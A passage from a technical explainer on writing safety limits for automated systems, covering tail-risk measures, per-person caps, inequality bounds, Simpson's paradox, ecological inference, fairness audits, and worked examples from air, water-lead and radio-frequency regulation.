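Křetínský and Meggendorfer show that the difficulty of verification depends on the quantity being limited. If each run ends with a single payoff, or if the payoff is a long-run average, a computer can find the best policy for one CVaR limit in polynomial time. If several quantities have limits at once, the problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case efficiently. Totals that accumulate over a run can be harder still. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes*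 (2023) shows that deciding whether a policy can keep the CVaR of such a total past a threshold is at least as hard as the Positivity problem, which is to decide whether every term of a sequence defined by a linear recurrence is non-negative. Mathematicians know no general method for solving it. These results concern finding an exact optimum, but a certificate doesn't need one, so a developer who already has a policy can look for a good enough upper bound instead.

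Some authors write "CVaR at 0.1" for the worst 10% of cases and others write "CVaR at 0.9" for the same thing, so readers also need to check which convention an author uses.

### A cap for each person

A cap can limit each resident's exposure, so that *x*ᵢ ≤ 50 for every resident *i*. If exposure is uncertain, it can limit each resident's probability of injury instead:

P(*x*ᵢ > 50) ≤ *p*ᵢ for every resident *i*

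The town fails both versions, because 200 residents are certain to exceed 50.

Because the cap applies to each resident separately, the verifier can check one resident at a time. A single model of all 10,000 exposures would have far too many states to check. If the plant has 1,000 states and exposure has 100 levels, a model of the plant and one resident has 100,000 states, so checking all 10,000 residents means checking a billion states in total, which ordinary computers can handle. This works only if one resident's exposure does not depend on the others'. In an epidemic, a person's risk depends on who else is infected, so a model of one person at a time would need an assumption about everyone else.

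A cap for each person doesn't limit the total. It would allow all 10,000 residents to receive 49, which injures nobody if injury really begins at 50. If it turns out to begin at 45, the whole town has been injured. The original limit of 10 on the mean would have prevented this, so an author who adds a cap has good reason to keep the limit on the mean as well.

### Futures and people are different tails

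Suppose each of three plants injures 200 residents a year on average:

- Plant A gives the same 200 residents 57 every year and everyone else 7.
- Plant B gives everyone 7 in 98% of futures and everyone 57 in the other 2%.
- Plant C draws 200 residents by lot each year, gives them 57, and gives everyone else 7.

| CVaR of | Plant A | Plant B | Plant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town's mean, over the worst 2% of futures | 8 | 57 | 8 |
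| Residents' expected exposures, over the worst-off 2% of residents | 57 | 8 | 8 |
| All pairs of a resident and a future, over the worst 2% of pairs | 57 | 57 | 57 |

Plant A meets a limit of 50 on the worst futures, because the town's mean is the same in every future. Plant B meets a limit on the worst-off residents, because all residents have the same expected exposure. Plant C meets both limits, although it is certain to injure 200 people every year.

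Plant C passes because the calculation averages over the draw before comparing residents. Economists and philosophers distinguish risk *ex ante*, before the draw, from harm *ex post*, after it. Ex ante, each resident of plant C's town has the same 2% chance of injury, but ex post, 200 people are injured. To detect them, the calculation has to find the worst-off residents within each future before averaging over futures.

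Many people would still prefer plant C to plant A because it shares the danger equally. Both plants cause the same number of injuries in a single year, but plant C injures more people over time. After 35 years, about half the residents would have been injured at least once (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%), whereas plant A would have injured the same 200 people repeatedly. An author who cares about both fairness and the number of victims therefore needs two limits, as regulators of major hazards do.

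Pooling every resident in every future catches all three plants, but it can miss harm to small groups. If one resident received 57 in every future and everyone else received 7, the worst 2% of resident-future pairs would average only 7.25.

### How individual caps add up

The *union bound* turns caps on individual risks into a limit on the risk that anybody is harmed. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

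P(anyone is harmed) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

If each of 10,000 residents has a risk of at most 1 in a million, the chance that anyone is harmed is at most 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1%, however the risks are related. Suppose each risk is exactly 1 in a million. If the plant can harm at most one person, chosen at random, the chance that anyone is harmed is exactly 1%. If the risks are independent, it is about 0.995%, and if the only possible accident would harm everyone at once, it is 1 in a million. The expected number of people harmed is 0.01 in all three cases, because it is the sum of the individual risks.

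The shares don't have to be equal. An author could allow 100 plant workers a risk of 50 in a million each and the other 9,900 residents 0.5 in a million each, which adds up to just under 1%. If the caps apply per year, the risks also add up over time, and the bound for 30 years is about 30%.

The union bound can be far too cautious when one accident could harm many people. At the apartment block, where one toxic release would kill all 100 residents, it gives a 1% chance that somebody dies, 100 times the true figure. Statisticians call the method of dividing an overall allowance among separate limits the Bonferroni approximation. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022), in *Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constraints*, cite earlier work which found that it can perform poorly even with the best possible division. When a verifier knows that one accident could harm several people, it should calculate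 the probability of that accident directly.

### Training systems to meet tail limits

Recent experiments give mixed evidence on whether tail limits make learned systems safer. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms that limit expected cost, on simulated tasks in which a robot must navigate around hazards. With a budget of 25, the average cost of the worst 10% of runs ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the figures partly reflect algorithms failing to meet their own limit. The mean hid a bad tail most clearly for one algorithm that stayed within the budget, with an average cost of 19, but averaged 139 in its worst 10% of runs.

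They then tried four kinds of stricter or tail-aware limits in 38 training runs on two of these tasks, but the robots stopped earning reward before the tail came within budget. On three of four simulated locomotion tasks with a speed limit, their own tail-aware method met the tail limit in every training run. A variant that penalised only the mean cost also succeeded on both tasks where they tried it. They suggest that the two kinds of task differ in how often a robot can produce a run that is both safe and successful. That explanation fits the results, but most of the results rest on three training runs per task, and each tail figure averages only ten episodes.

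He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, compared seven methods for steering a simulated robot around obstacles:

| Method | Limit during training | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | None | 15% |
| TD7 | None | 12% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Expected cost | 36% |
| RCPO | Expected cost | 4% |
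| WCSAC | CVaR | 12% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 24% |
| VIA (their own) | CVaR | 1.7% |

The best method uses CVaR, but so does one of the worst, and RCPO did well with an expected-cost limit. The gap between RCPO and VIA is smaller than the spread between repeated training runs. There is better evidence for limiting a narrow tail, because only the width of the tail changed in that comparison. Collisions fell from 12% of runs to 1.7% when VIA limited cost over the worst 10% of runs instead of the worst 90%.

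He and colleagues also checked the trained policies formally. They proved limits on the actions that the robot's neural network could choose if its sensors were slightly wrong, then simulated a sample of those actions to test whether they led to a collision. RCPO had a lower average cost than VIA (1.17 against 1.52), but VIA passed the check in a larger share of states. The check took about 2.5 seconds per state, even for a very small network.

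Tail limits also have drawbacks. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods with CVaR limits become too cautious when every state carries a cost, and may fail to reach the goal. In language-model training, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared an expected-cost limit with limits that give more weight to the worst responses. The share of safe responses rose from 93% to 97% with CVaR weighting, but the average cost got worse because this weighting ignores everything outside the tail. The same cost model guided the training and judged the responses. On a separate set of harmful prompts, an independent judge preferred the CVaR model's response in 29% of cases and the other model's in 25%, with ties in the rest, which is too small a difference to show an advantage.

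These tails cover runs or responses, so they don't necessarily protect particular people. Chittepu and colleagues pool all prompts and responses, so a model that always answers one rare question dangerously could pass if that question makes up a small enough part of the pool. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that takes the worst share of responses to each prompt separately, which would expose the dangerous answer if that question is among the prompts evaluated.

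### Choosing a form

An author should usually combine these limits. For the town, the author might keep the original limit on the mean and add a cap on each resident's risk and a limit on the probability that anyone is injured.

| Limit | What it misses | When it is the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Rare disasters, and small groups with high exposure | Harm adds up evenly and no single case is catastrophic, as with total emissions or energy use |
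| Chance constraint or percentile | How bad the cases beyond the limit are, and what several systems do together | Any violation is about equally bad, and the analyst knows the tail well |
| Temporal-logic bound on probability | Harm that the model's states do not mark, and the number of victims | The specification concerns a definite event or sequence of events, such as a vessel bursting |
| CVaR | Groups or futures too small to dominate the chosen tail | The severity of the worst cases matters, and the author can justify the size of the tail |
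| Cap on each person's exposure | The total, and errors in the level at which injury begins | The model can predict each person's exposure, and the injurious level is well established |
| Cap on each person's probability of harm | Many people harmed together, and the total number of victims | Nobody should bear a large risk for others, and a second limit covers the number of victims |

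## Testing whether a variable can hide harm

An author who has chosen a form for a limit still has to check whether harm could occur without breaking it. The check needs no measurements from the town. It uses only the definition of each variable in the specification and the limit on it:

1. List everything the variable averages or merges, whether people, places, times or kinds of state.
2. Take a value that the limit allows, normally the limit itself.
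3. Search the fibre of that value (all the fine states that share it) for the worst one.
4. If that state is unacceptable, the variable can hide harm.

In the town, the limit on the mean is 10, so the 10,000 residents can receive 100,000 units between them. If the analyst looks for the highest single exposure, the worst state gives all 100,000 units to one resident. If she counts injuries, the worst state puts 1,999 residents just above 50, the most possible. The mean therefore fails by either measure. It would pass only with a limit of 0.005, because one resident who received everything would then get exactly 50. That limit is 2,000 times stricter, and the plant probably could not run under it.

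The analyst can remove implausible states from the search, such as one where a single person receives a whole town's exposure from a plant. She should write down why, because the guarantee will depend on that reason being true. "The wind spreads the plume over at least 100 homes" is a good reason because a meteorologist can check it.

Merged labels need a different kind of search, because they have no total to share out. For an alarm panel that reads "no alarm", somebody has to list the conditions that produce this reading, such as clear air, a flat battery, a cut cable or a taped-over detector. Smoke could be present in all of these except clear air, so the label fails the test. A pass would be weaker evidence than for an average, because arithmetic covers every possible state, whereas a list covers only the states somebody thought of.

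### How harm grows with exposure

The simplest case is harm proportional to exposure. Suppose each unit adds 1 in a million to a resident's yearly risk of death. When the mean is 8, the residents share 80,000 units, so the expected number of deaths is 0.08 a year in every fine state with that mean. The mean determines this total but not how the risk is distributed. The 200 residents at 57 face eight times the risk of their neighbours at 7. With the same mean, 800 residents could instead receive 100 units each and everyone else none, which would put those 800 at HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000.

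Harm is *convex* if each extra unit of exposure does at least as much damage as the one before it. Suppose two people receive 8 units each, and then six units are moved from one to the other, so that they receive 2 and 14. The second person suffers the damage of units 9 to 14, and the first avoids the damage of units 3 to 8. Units 9 to 14 do at least as much damage as units 3 to 8, so total harm cannot fall. If each person's harm is the square of their exposure, total harm rises from 64 + 64 = 128 to 4 + 196 = 200.

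*Jensen's inequality* extends this to any number of people. If *h*(*x*) is the harm from exposure *x* and *h* is convex, then

average of *h*(*x*) ≥ *h*(average of *x*)

The proof uses a straight line that touches the curve of *h* at the mean exposure. A convex curve never drops below such a line, so each person's harm is at least the line's height at that person's exposure. Average harm is therefore at least the line's average height over everybody, which equals its height at the mean exposure, *h*(average of *x*).

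With squared exposure, the difference between the two sides is the variance. The town's average squared exposure is 113, which is the square of the mean (64) plus the variance (49). A model that calculated harm from the mean alone would account for only 57% of the harm.

A threshold for injury is not convex, because going from 49 to 51 injures a resident, while going from 51 to 100 adds no injury. An estimate from the mean can therefore be too low or too high. At a mean of 8, the estimate is zero injuries, but 200 residents are injured. At a mean of 60, the estimate is 10,000 injuries, but if half the residents received 120 and the others nothing, only 5,000 would be injured.

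If each additional unit does less damage than the one before, Jensen's inequality reverses and the mean overstates total harm. An author who can show that harm behaves this way can use the mean as an upper bound on the total, and then needs a separate limit only for how the harm is shared.

### How many injuries a mean can hide

The verifier proves a limit of 10, but suppose the analyst also knows that the mean is actually 8. Every resident at 50 or more takes at least 50 of the 80,000 units, and nobody can receive less than zero, so at most 80,000 / 50 = 1,600 residents can be at 50 or more. This is *Markov's inequality*:

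share of people at *a* or more ≤ mean / *a*

The mean alone cannot give a much better bound than 1,600, because a state with 1,600 residents at 50 and 8,400 at zero has the same mean. Injury begins above 50, so at most 1,599 residents could be injured. The true number is 200, an eighth of the bound.

The analyst can get much closer if she also knows that the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 7. *Cantelli's inequality* gives the share of people at least *k* above the mean, where σ is the standard deviation:

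share of people at mean + *k* or more ≤ σ² / (σ² + *k*²)

For an exposure of 50, *k* is 42, and the bound is 49 / (49 + 1,764) = 1/37, or about 270 residents.

The proof works like Markov's, with squared distances in place of units. It uses each resident's squared distance from 6.83, a reference point slightly below the mean of 8. The average squared distance is the variance plus the squared gap between 6.83 and 8, which is 49 + 1.36 = 50.36. A resident at 50 or more is at least 43.17 away and so contributes at least 1,863 to the total. If more than 50.36 / 1,863 = 2.7% of residents were at 50 or more, the average would exceed 50.36. Other reference points also give valid bounds, but 6.83, which is 8 − 49/42, gives the tightest.

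The standard deviation is harder to establish than the mean. An engineer may be able to work out the mean from the total amount that reaches the town, without testing anyone. Estimating the standard deviation requires readings from many residents or a trustworthy model of how exposure spreads. A random sample of 100 residents has a 13% chance of missing all 200 people at 57. Every reading would then be 7, the estimated standard deviation would be zero, and the analyst would wrongly conclude from Cantelli's inequality that there are no injuries. The only warning would be the difference between the sample's average of 7 and the town's average of 8. Tracking the standard deviation as well as the mean adds a modest amount of work for the verifier. If the model records both quantities on 100 levels, it has 10,000 states instead of 100.

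A simpler fact may give a better bound. Suppose the exposure comes mostly from mains water, and tests at the cleanest end of the network show that everyone receives at least 7 units. That leaves only 10,000 units to distribute above this minimum. A resident needs 43 of them to reach 50, so at most 232 residents can. The minimum is much less useful for limiting severity, because one resident could still receive all the remaining units.

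| What the analyst knows | Most residents at 50 or more | Highest possible exposure | What it takes to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean is at most 10 | 2,000 | 100,000 | Only the verifier's proof |
| The mean is 8 | 1,600 | 80,000 | The total that reaches the town |
| The mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 7 | 270 | 708 | Readings from many residents, or a model of the spread |
| The mean is 8 and nobody is below 7 | 232 | 10,007 | Evidence about the least exposed residents |
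| All 10,000 exposures | 200 | 57 | A reading for every resident |

The analyst can use a linear program to combine such facts. Its unknowns are the shares of residents at each exposure level, and each average she knows gives one linear equation in those shares. A solver then finds the largest possible share of residents exposed above 50. She can run the program before anyone collects data, so she can also use it to compare how much different measurements would tighten the bound.

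### Fine particles in the air

Real regulations make good exercises for the test because regulators chose their averages deliberately and critics have disputed them. Fine particles (PM2.5) are airborne particles up to 2.5 micrometres across that can cause cardiovascular disease. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets two health limits on them, an annual mean of 9 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) and a 98th percentile of 35 µg/m³ for 24-hour averages, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). Compliance with each limit depends on a three-year average.

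In 2024, EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particulate matter from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter. A federal appeals court upheld the change on 26 June 2026 and rejected the Trump administration's request to cancel it (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). Industry groups have since asked the Supreme Court to review that decision (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*).

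The 98th percentile leaves out the seven most polluted days of a year. If the air in a place holds 5 µg/m³ on 358 days and 213 µg/m³ on the other seven, its annual mean is (358 × 5 + 7 × 213) / 365 = 8.99 and its 98th percentile is 5. It meets both limits despite seven days at about six times the daily limit. Averaging over three years hides more, because two years with a mean of 6 followed by one with a mean of 15 average 9, which still meets the annual limit.

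The short-term limits on other pollutants leave out seven days or fewer, depending on their form:

| Pollutant | Short-term health limit | What each year's figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 9 parts per million over 8 hours, which an area may exceed once a year | One 8-hour period |
| Ozone | 0.07 parts per million over 8 hours, for the fourth-highest day | 3 days |
| Sulfur dioxide | 75 parts per billion over 1 hour, at the 99th percentile of days | 3 days |
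| Nitrogen dioxide | 100 parts per billion over 1 hour, at the 98th percentile of days | 7 days |
| Fine particles | 35 µg/m³ over 24 hours, at the 98th percentile of days | 7 days |

EPA uses a percentile because the most extreme days often depend on unusual weather, and a limit on the single worst day would move areas in and out of compliance by chance. It relies mainly on the annual limit, since measures that lower the annual mean usually lower pollution on the bad days too. This is reasonable if illness rises roughly in proportion to exposure, because the mean then determines total harm.

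The American Lung Association wanted EPA to go further in 2024 and set an annual limit of 8 and a daily limit of 25. A lower daily limit would catch more places with frequent moderate spikes, but it would still leave out the worst seven days. A limit on the average of those seven days, a CVaR over the worst 2% of days, would include them.

The annual mean also averages across places. Residents of California's San Joaquin Valley met the inspectors in July 2024 and described asthma, miscarriages and cancers that they feared were linked to the air. On one sign, they protested that their community had to bear the weight of the pollution. A regional average is not enough to assess that complaint, because it does not show how polluted the air is in each neighbourhood.

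Some monitors also run only one day in three, six or twelve. The measured mean is then consistent with any level of pollution on the days in between, and because the schedule is published, a polluter can time emissions for those days.

### Lead in tap water

Lead usually enters drinking water from pipes and fittings in or near people's homes, after the water has left the treatment works, so neighbouring houses can have very different levels. American utilities sample the taps of selected homes and compare the 90th percentile of the lead levels with an "action level". If the percentile is higher, the utility has to act, for example by treating the water to make it less corrosive.

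EPA's latest rule, from October 2024, lowers the action level from 15 to 10 parts per billion. Utilities have three years to prepare, according to Smart Water Magazine's *Trump administration upholds Biden era rule mandating nationwide lead pipe*, so the old level applies until late 2027.

If a utility samples 100 homes, the water in ten of them can contain any amount of lead without raising the 90th percentile. A child in one of those homes could drink water at 500 ppb while the utility reports 5 ppb. Homes that nobody sampled could also have high lead levels.

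The percentile works better as a test of the utility's water than as protection for each household. A single high sample may come from an old tap that the utility doesn't own, but high results in more than a tenth of homes suggest that the water is too corrosive. EPA has never treated the action level as a safe dose, and its health goal for lead in water is zero.

The rules also reduce what the percentile can hide. ALL4's *Lead Copper Rule Improvements Update* explains that utilities must give priority to homes likely to have the highest lead levels. Suppose 1,000 of a town's 10,000 homes have lead pipes and the rest have no lead. If the utility sampled homes at random, all 1,000 could have high levels and the 90th percentile might still be low. If it samples only homes with lead pipes, and the sample represents them well, no more than about 100 can have high levels while the percentile stays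 low.

The new rule also changes sampling at homes with lead service lines, the pipes that connect a house to the main. Samplers take both the first and the fifth litre from the tap, and the higher result counts. The first litre has mostly been standing in the tap and indoor plumbing, so it can miss lead from the service line.

An earlier revision of the EPA's lead and copper rule required utilities to "find-and-fix" the source of lead whenever a single home's sample exceeded 15 ppb, according to Jenner & Block's *EPA Plans to Improve Lead and Copper Drinking Water Rule*. This is a cap for each person, but only in sampled homes.

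The most effective answer is to remove the lead service lines. The 2024 rule requires utilities to replace nearly all of them by 2037, which would protect even homes that nobody ever tests. The American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, is challenging the rule in court. It argues that EPA has no authority over pipes on private property and that the schedule is unrealistic. The American College of Physicians (2026) and other medical groups filed a brief supporting the rule, focusing on harm to children. The court was due to hear the case on 30 September 2026, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026).

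### Radio waves in the body

A phone against the head heats some tissue more than the rest. Engineers measure this with the specific absorption rate (SAR), the power that tissue absorbs per kilogram. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits the public's SAR to 0.08 W/kg averaged over the whole body and 1.6 W/kg averaged over any 1 g cube of tissue, according to eCFR's *Radiofrequency radiation exposure limits*. Many other countries follow guidelines from the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), which limit SAR in the head and torso to 2 W/kg averaged over a 10 g cube.

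The whole-body limit would be a poor safeguard without a local one, because a 70 kg adult could absorb the full 5.6 W it allows in one small spot. The local limits have the same weakness on a smaller scale. If one gram of a 10 g piece of tissue absorbs 11 W/kg and the other nine absorb 1 W/kg each, the average is 2 W/kg. This meets ICNIRP's limit, but the hottest gram absorbs almost seven times the FCC's limit. Within the FCC's 1 g cube, a tenth of a gram could in turn absorb 16 W/kg, and making the cube smaller would never fully solve the problem.

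Regulators therefore have to justify the size of the cube with physics. Tissue conducts heat and blood carries it away, so the temperature at a point depends on how much energy the surrounding region absorbs. This means a tiny hot spot cannot stay much hotter than the tissue around it, which removes many of the worst states from the fibre. ICNIRP's 1998 guidelines averaged over 10 g of connected tissue of any shape, but ICNIRP switched to a cube in 2020 because it better approximates the rise in temperature. Reactor designers have a similar problem with fuel, so they limit the ratio of the highest local power to the average.

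ICNIRP found that some of its older averages were too coarse. Above 6 GHz, where the body absorbs energy near the surface, its limits apply to power per unit of skin area. Averaging over 20 cm² would allow a 4 cm² patch to receive five times the limit if the rest received nothing. ICNIRP therefore reduced the averaging area to 4 cm² and added a limit averaged over 1 cm² for the narrow beams that can occur above 30 GHz.

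It also added limits on brief exposures, because a short, intense burst can overheat tissue even if the six-minute average is acceptable. The FCC's rule allows averaging over up to 30 minutes, so one minute at 48 W/kg followed by 29 minutes at zero would meet its limit of 1.6 W/kg.

The FCC also merges different kinds of tissue. It classes the outer ear as an extremity, along with hands and feet, and allows extremities 4 W/kg over 10 g. FCC (2020) confirmed this classification. The ear contains no vital organ, which is a reason for a looser limit, but many people hold a phone against it. Anyone who knows only that a device meets the extremity limit cannot tell whether the energy went into a foot or an ear.

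The bioengineer James Lin objects that ICNIRP originally chose its limit of 2 W/kg, averaged over 10 g of tissue, without a clear biophysical rationale. ICNIRP's later work on temperature answers part of this objection, at least for the size and shape of the cube of tissue used for averaging, but only if heat is the sole harm that matters. According to Hirata et al. (2021), the designers of the main international limits aimed to prevent excessive heating. If radio waves also caused harm in some other way, an average chosen to predict temperature might hide it.

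In the US, a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's finding that exposure below its limits does not cause cancer. But it told the agency to reconsider three issues, including its test procedures for phones and the effects of exposure on children and over the long term. Mondaq's *Wireless Roundup (October 2026)* (2026) reports that the FCC asked for new evidence on these issues on 17 September 2026, with comments due by 22 October. The limits have not changed.

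## Finding group harms that disappear in totals

A total can improve while every group inside it gets worse. Suppose a delivery company has 1,000 couriers, half on motorbikes and half in vans, and an AI system plans their work. The safety specification caps the share of couriers injured in a year at 4%. The company exceeds the limit, so the developer updates the system.

| | Motorbike couriers injured | Van couriers injured | All couriers injured |
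|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50 of 500 (10%) | 5 of 500 (1%) | 55 of 1,000 (5.5%) |
| After the update | 24 of 200 (12%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) |

Both jobs have become more dangerous, but the company now meets the limit. This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that appears in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In Koopman and Widen's example of robotaxis and pedestrians, the total fell because other road users were safer. Here the total fell only because 300 more couriers drive vans.

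An analyst can separate the effects of the two changes by applying the new injury rates to the old mix of couriers. With 500 on motorbikes and 500 in vans, 67.5 people would be injured a year, or 6.75%. The higher rates therefore raised the overall rate by 1.25 percentage points, and the new mix lowered it by 3.15. At the new rates, the company would pass if 238 or fewer of its 1,000 couriers rode motorbikes.

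A reversal is possible only if the groups differ enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox*, a treatment raises the recovery rate from 57% to 61% among men and from 40% to 44% among women, but the combined figures show no benefit. Untreated men still recover more often than treated women, so the combined rate depends heavily on how many men and how many women receive the treatment. For the couriers, driving a van after the update (1.5%) is still much safer than riding a motorbike before it (10%). If the lowest group rate after a change is higher than the highest group rate before it, no change of mix can hide the deterioration.

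### When to split a total and when not to

Whether a regulator should welcome the update depends on why 300 more couriers drive vans. If the system moved them from motorbikes, their risk fell from 10% to 1.5%, which prevents 25.5 injuries a year. The 200 couriers who stayed on motorbikes suffer four more injuries a year than before, and the 500 who already drove vans suffer 2.5 more, so the update prevents 19 injuries a year overall. In that case, the total is the right measure of the system's effect.

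Or perhaps the company sold part of its motorbike business and hired van drivers for reasons unrelated to the system. The table would be the same, but in that case the update made everybody's job more dangerous, and the regulator should compare each group's risk before and after the update.

Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, argues that this is true in general. The data alone cannot settle which table to use, because the answer depends on what causes what. He gives an example with 80 patients, half of whom take a drug:

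| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Men recover more often than women with or without the drug, and they are also more likely to take it. The drug looks good overall only because most of the people who take it are men. The separate rows for men and women are right, so doctors shouldn't prescribe it.

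The same numbers could describe patients with low and high blood pressure after treatment, rather than men and women. In this example, doctors give out the drug at random, and it works by lowering blood pressure. Thirty of the 40 treated patients end up with low pressure, compared with ten of the 40 untreated patients. Comparing patients with the same blood pressure removes the drug's main benefit and leaves only its side effects. Splitting the total would therefore lead doctors to withhold a drug that raises recovery from 40% to 50%.

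Splitting a total into groups can also make something dangerous look safe. Among babies with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not, even though smoking makes infant death more likely overall. This happens because smoking lowers birth weight, while small babies of nonsmokers are often small for more dangerous reasons.

Pearl's *back-door criterion* is a rule for making this choice. The analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Splitting by a variable gives the right answer if two conditions hold:

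1. The action does not affect the variable, directly or indirectly.
2. The variable blocks every path between the action and the outcome that has an arrow pointing into the action. Such a path creates an association that the action did not cause.

Sex meets both conditions in the drug example, because the drug does not change it and it influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. Blood pressure after treatment fails the first condition because the drug can change it. Pearl shows that a variable measured before the action can also mislead if hidden causes link it to both the action and the outcome, so checking the timing is not enough.

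He also states the theorem behind the intuition that Simpson's paradox violates. If an action makes an event more likely in every group and does not change the groups' relative sizes, it must make the event more likely overall. The couriers' total could fall in the first story only because the system changed those sizes.

The diagram is the weak point because a verifier cannot detect a wrong one. As Pearl notes, several different diagrams can produce the same data. Whoever writes the specification should therefore record the evidence for each arrow, such as the company's records of who changed vehicles and why.

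The back-door criterion also identifies only which figures measure the system's effect. Even if the system moved 300 people to safer work, 200 couriers now face a 12% chance of injury each year and still need a limit on individual risk.

### What totals reveal about groups

Analysts often have only totals for whole areas, and comparing those areas can lead to badly wrong conclusions about people. The sociologist Robinson showed this in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). He used the 1930 US census to correlate illiteracy with race and with foreign birth, first across individuals and then across areas. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship.

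| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | Nine census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

In the second row, even the sign changes. About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the US, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. This was probably because immigrants had mostly settled in states with better schools. Drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups is now called the *ecological fallacy*.

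Robinson explained that a correlation between areas uses only each area's totals, and many combinations of individuals can produce the same totals. He also showed why larger areas usually give stronger correlations, so an analyst can change the result by redrawing the boundaries. He concluded that researchers could not substitute correlations between areas for correlations between people.

Totals still rule some things out. The *method of bounds*, which Duncan and Davis published in 1953, finds the lowest and highest rate of harm that a group could have. If a share T of the population comes to harm and a group makes up a share g of the population, then

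max(0, (T − (1 − g)) / g) ≤ the group's rate of harm ≤ min(1, T / g)

The upper limit assumes that all the harm falls on the group. The lower limit assumes that everyone outside the group is harmed first, so only the remaining harm falls on the group.

Totals can narrowly bound a rate in a large group without ruling out any rate in a small one, as Robinson's data show. In New England, 244,000 people were illiterate, and the population over the age of nine consisted of 76,000 Black people and 6,626,000 white people. These totals imply that between 2.5% and 3.7% of white people were illiterate, and the true figure was 3.6%. For Black people, the totals are consistent with any rate from 0% to 100%, and the true rate was about 5%.

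Totals for smaller areas can help a great deal if a group is concentrated in one of them. Suppose a system harms 400 of a town's 10,000 residents, which exactly meets a limit of 4%, and the town has two districts:

| | Residents over 70 | Other residents | Residents harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside | 1,900 | 100 | 300 |
| Hillside | 100 | 7,900 | 100 |
| Whole town | 2,000 | 8,000 | 400 |

The bottom row alone is consistent with harm to anywhere between 0% and 20% of the over-70s. But Riverside has only 100 younger residents, so at least 200 of the 300 people harmed there must be over 70. We can therefore tell, without a record of any victim's age, that between 200 and 400 of the town's over-70s were harmed, or 10% to 20%, compared with at most 2.5% of everybody else.

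The method makes no assumptions about how harm is distributed, but it usually gives wide ranges. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018) narrow them in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* by assuming that a group's average rate changes in a straight line as the group's share of an area's population changes. They tested this on 459 datasets where the true answer was known. In the datasets that met their conditions, the ranges became about 45% narrower on average and still contained the true figure more than 97% of the time.

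That is good evidence for using the narrower range to decide where to investigate. But that range may not contain the true value if the straight-line assumption is wrong, so a safety certificate should rely on the wider range. Similar reasoning can bound how many individuals an action harms in an experiment.

### Auditing many overlapping groups

When an auditor does have individual records, checking a few broad groups can miss harm to the smaller groups where they overlap. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Half of a population is Black and half white, and each half contains equal numbers of men and women. A system selects all the Black men and white women and nobody else. It selects 50% of men, 50% of women, 50% of Black people and 50% of white people, so it looks fair by race and by sex, but it selects no Black women. Kearns and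 colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering* and found that ordinary training methods can produce similar gaps on real data without anyone intending it.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because twenty yes-or-no attributes have over a million combinations. Kearns and colleagues therefore turn the audit into a prediction task. An auditor trains a model to predict the system's decisions from people's attributes alone. If the model predicts better than always guessing the more common decision, the auditor has found a group that the system treats differently. They prove that a method that can find such groups can also solve the prediction task, and vice versa.

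This equivalence also brings bad news, since some prediction tasks are so hard that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. An audit that finds nothing may just have used too weak a model. The following procedure uses their method and adds common precautions against findings that are due to chance:

1. Before looking at any outcomes, the auditor lists the attributes and the kinds of group to check, such as every combination of age band, sex, district and type of housing.
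2. She collects outcomes for people in all these groups, and samples small groups more heavily.
3. She divides the people at random into two halves and trains a model on the first half to predict harm from the attributes.
4. She takes the groups for which the model predicts the most harm and measures their actual harm in the second half.
5. She uses a causal diagram to work out whether the system causes the extra harm. If it does, the developer changes the system and she repeats the audit with new data.

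The first step matters because any imperfect system looks unfair to a group defined afterwards as "the people it got wrong".

#### Small groups and repeated tests

Kearns and colleagues multiply a group's share of the population by the gap between its rate and the overall rate, and require the result to stay below a chosen limit for every group. Weighting by size makes the audit feasible, because nobody can measure a tiny group's rate accurately, but it also lets small groups suffer large gaps. In the town with a safe average, 200 of 10,000 residents suffer injury. Even if some attribute identified exactly those 200, so that the group's injury rate was 100% against 2% overall, the result would be 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, which passes an audit with a limit of 0.02.

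Directly measuring each group against the 4% limit avoids this problem but takes more people. If an auditor observes 30 people in a group and none comes to harm, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence). She needs to observe 74 people with no harm to show that the rate is below 4%, and many more if a few of them come to harm.
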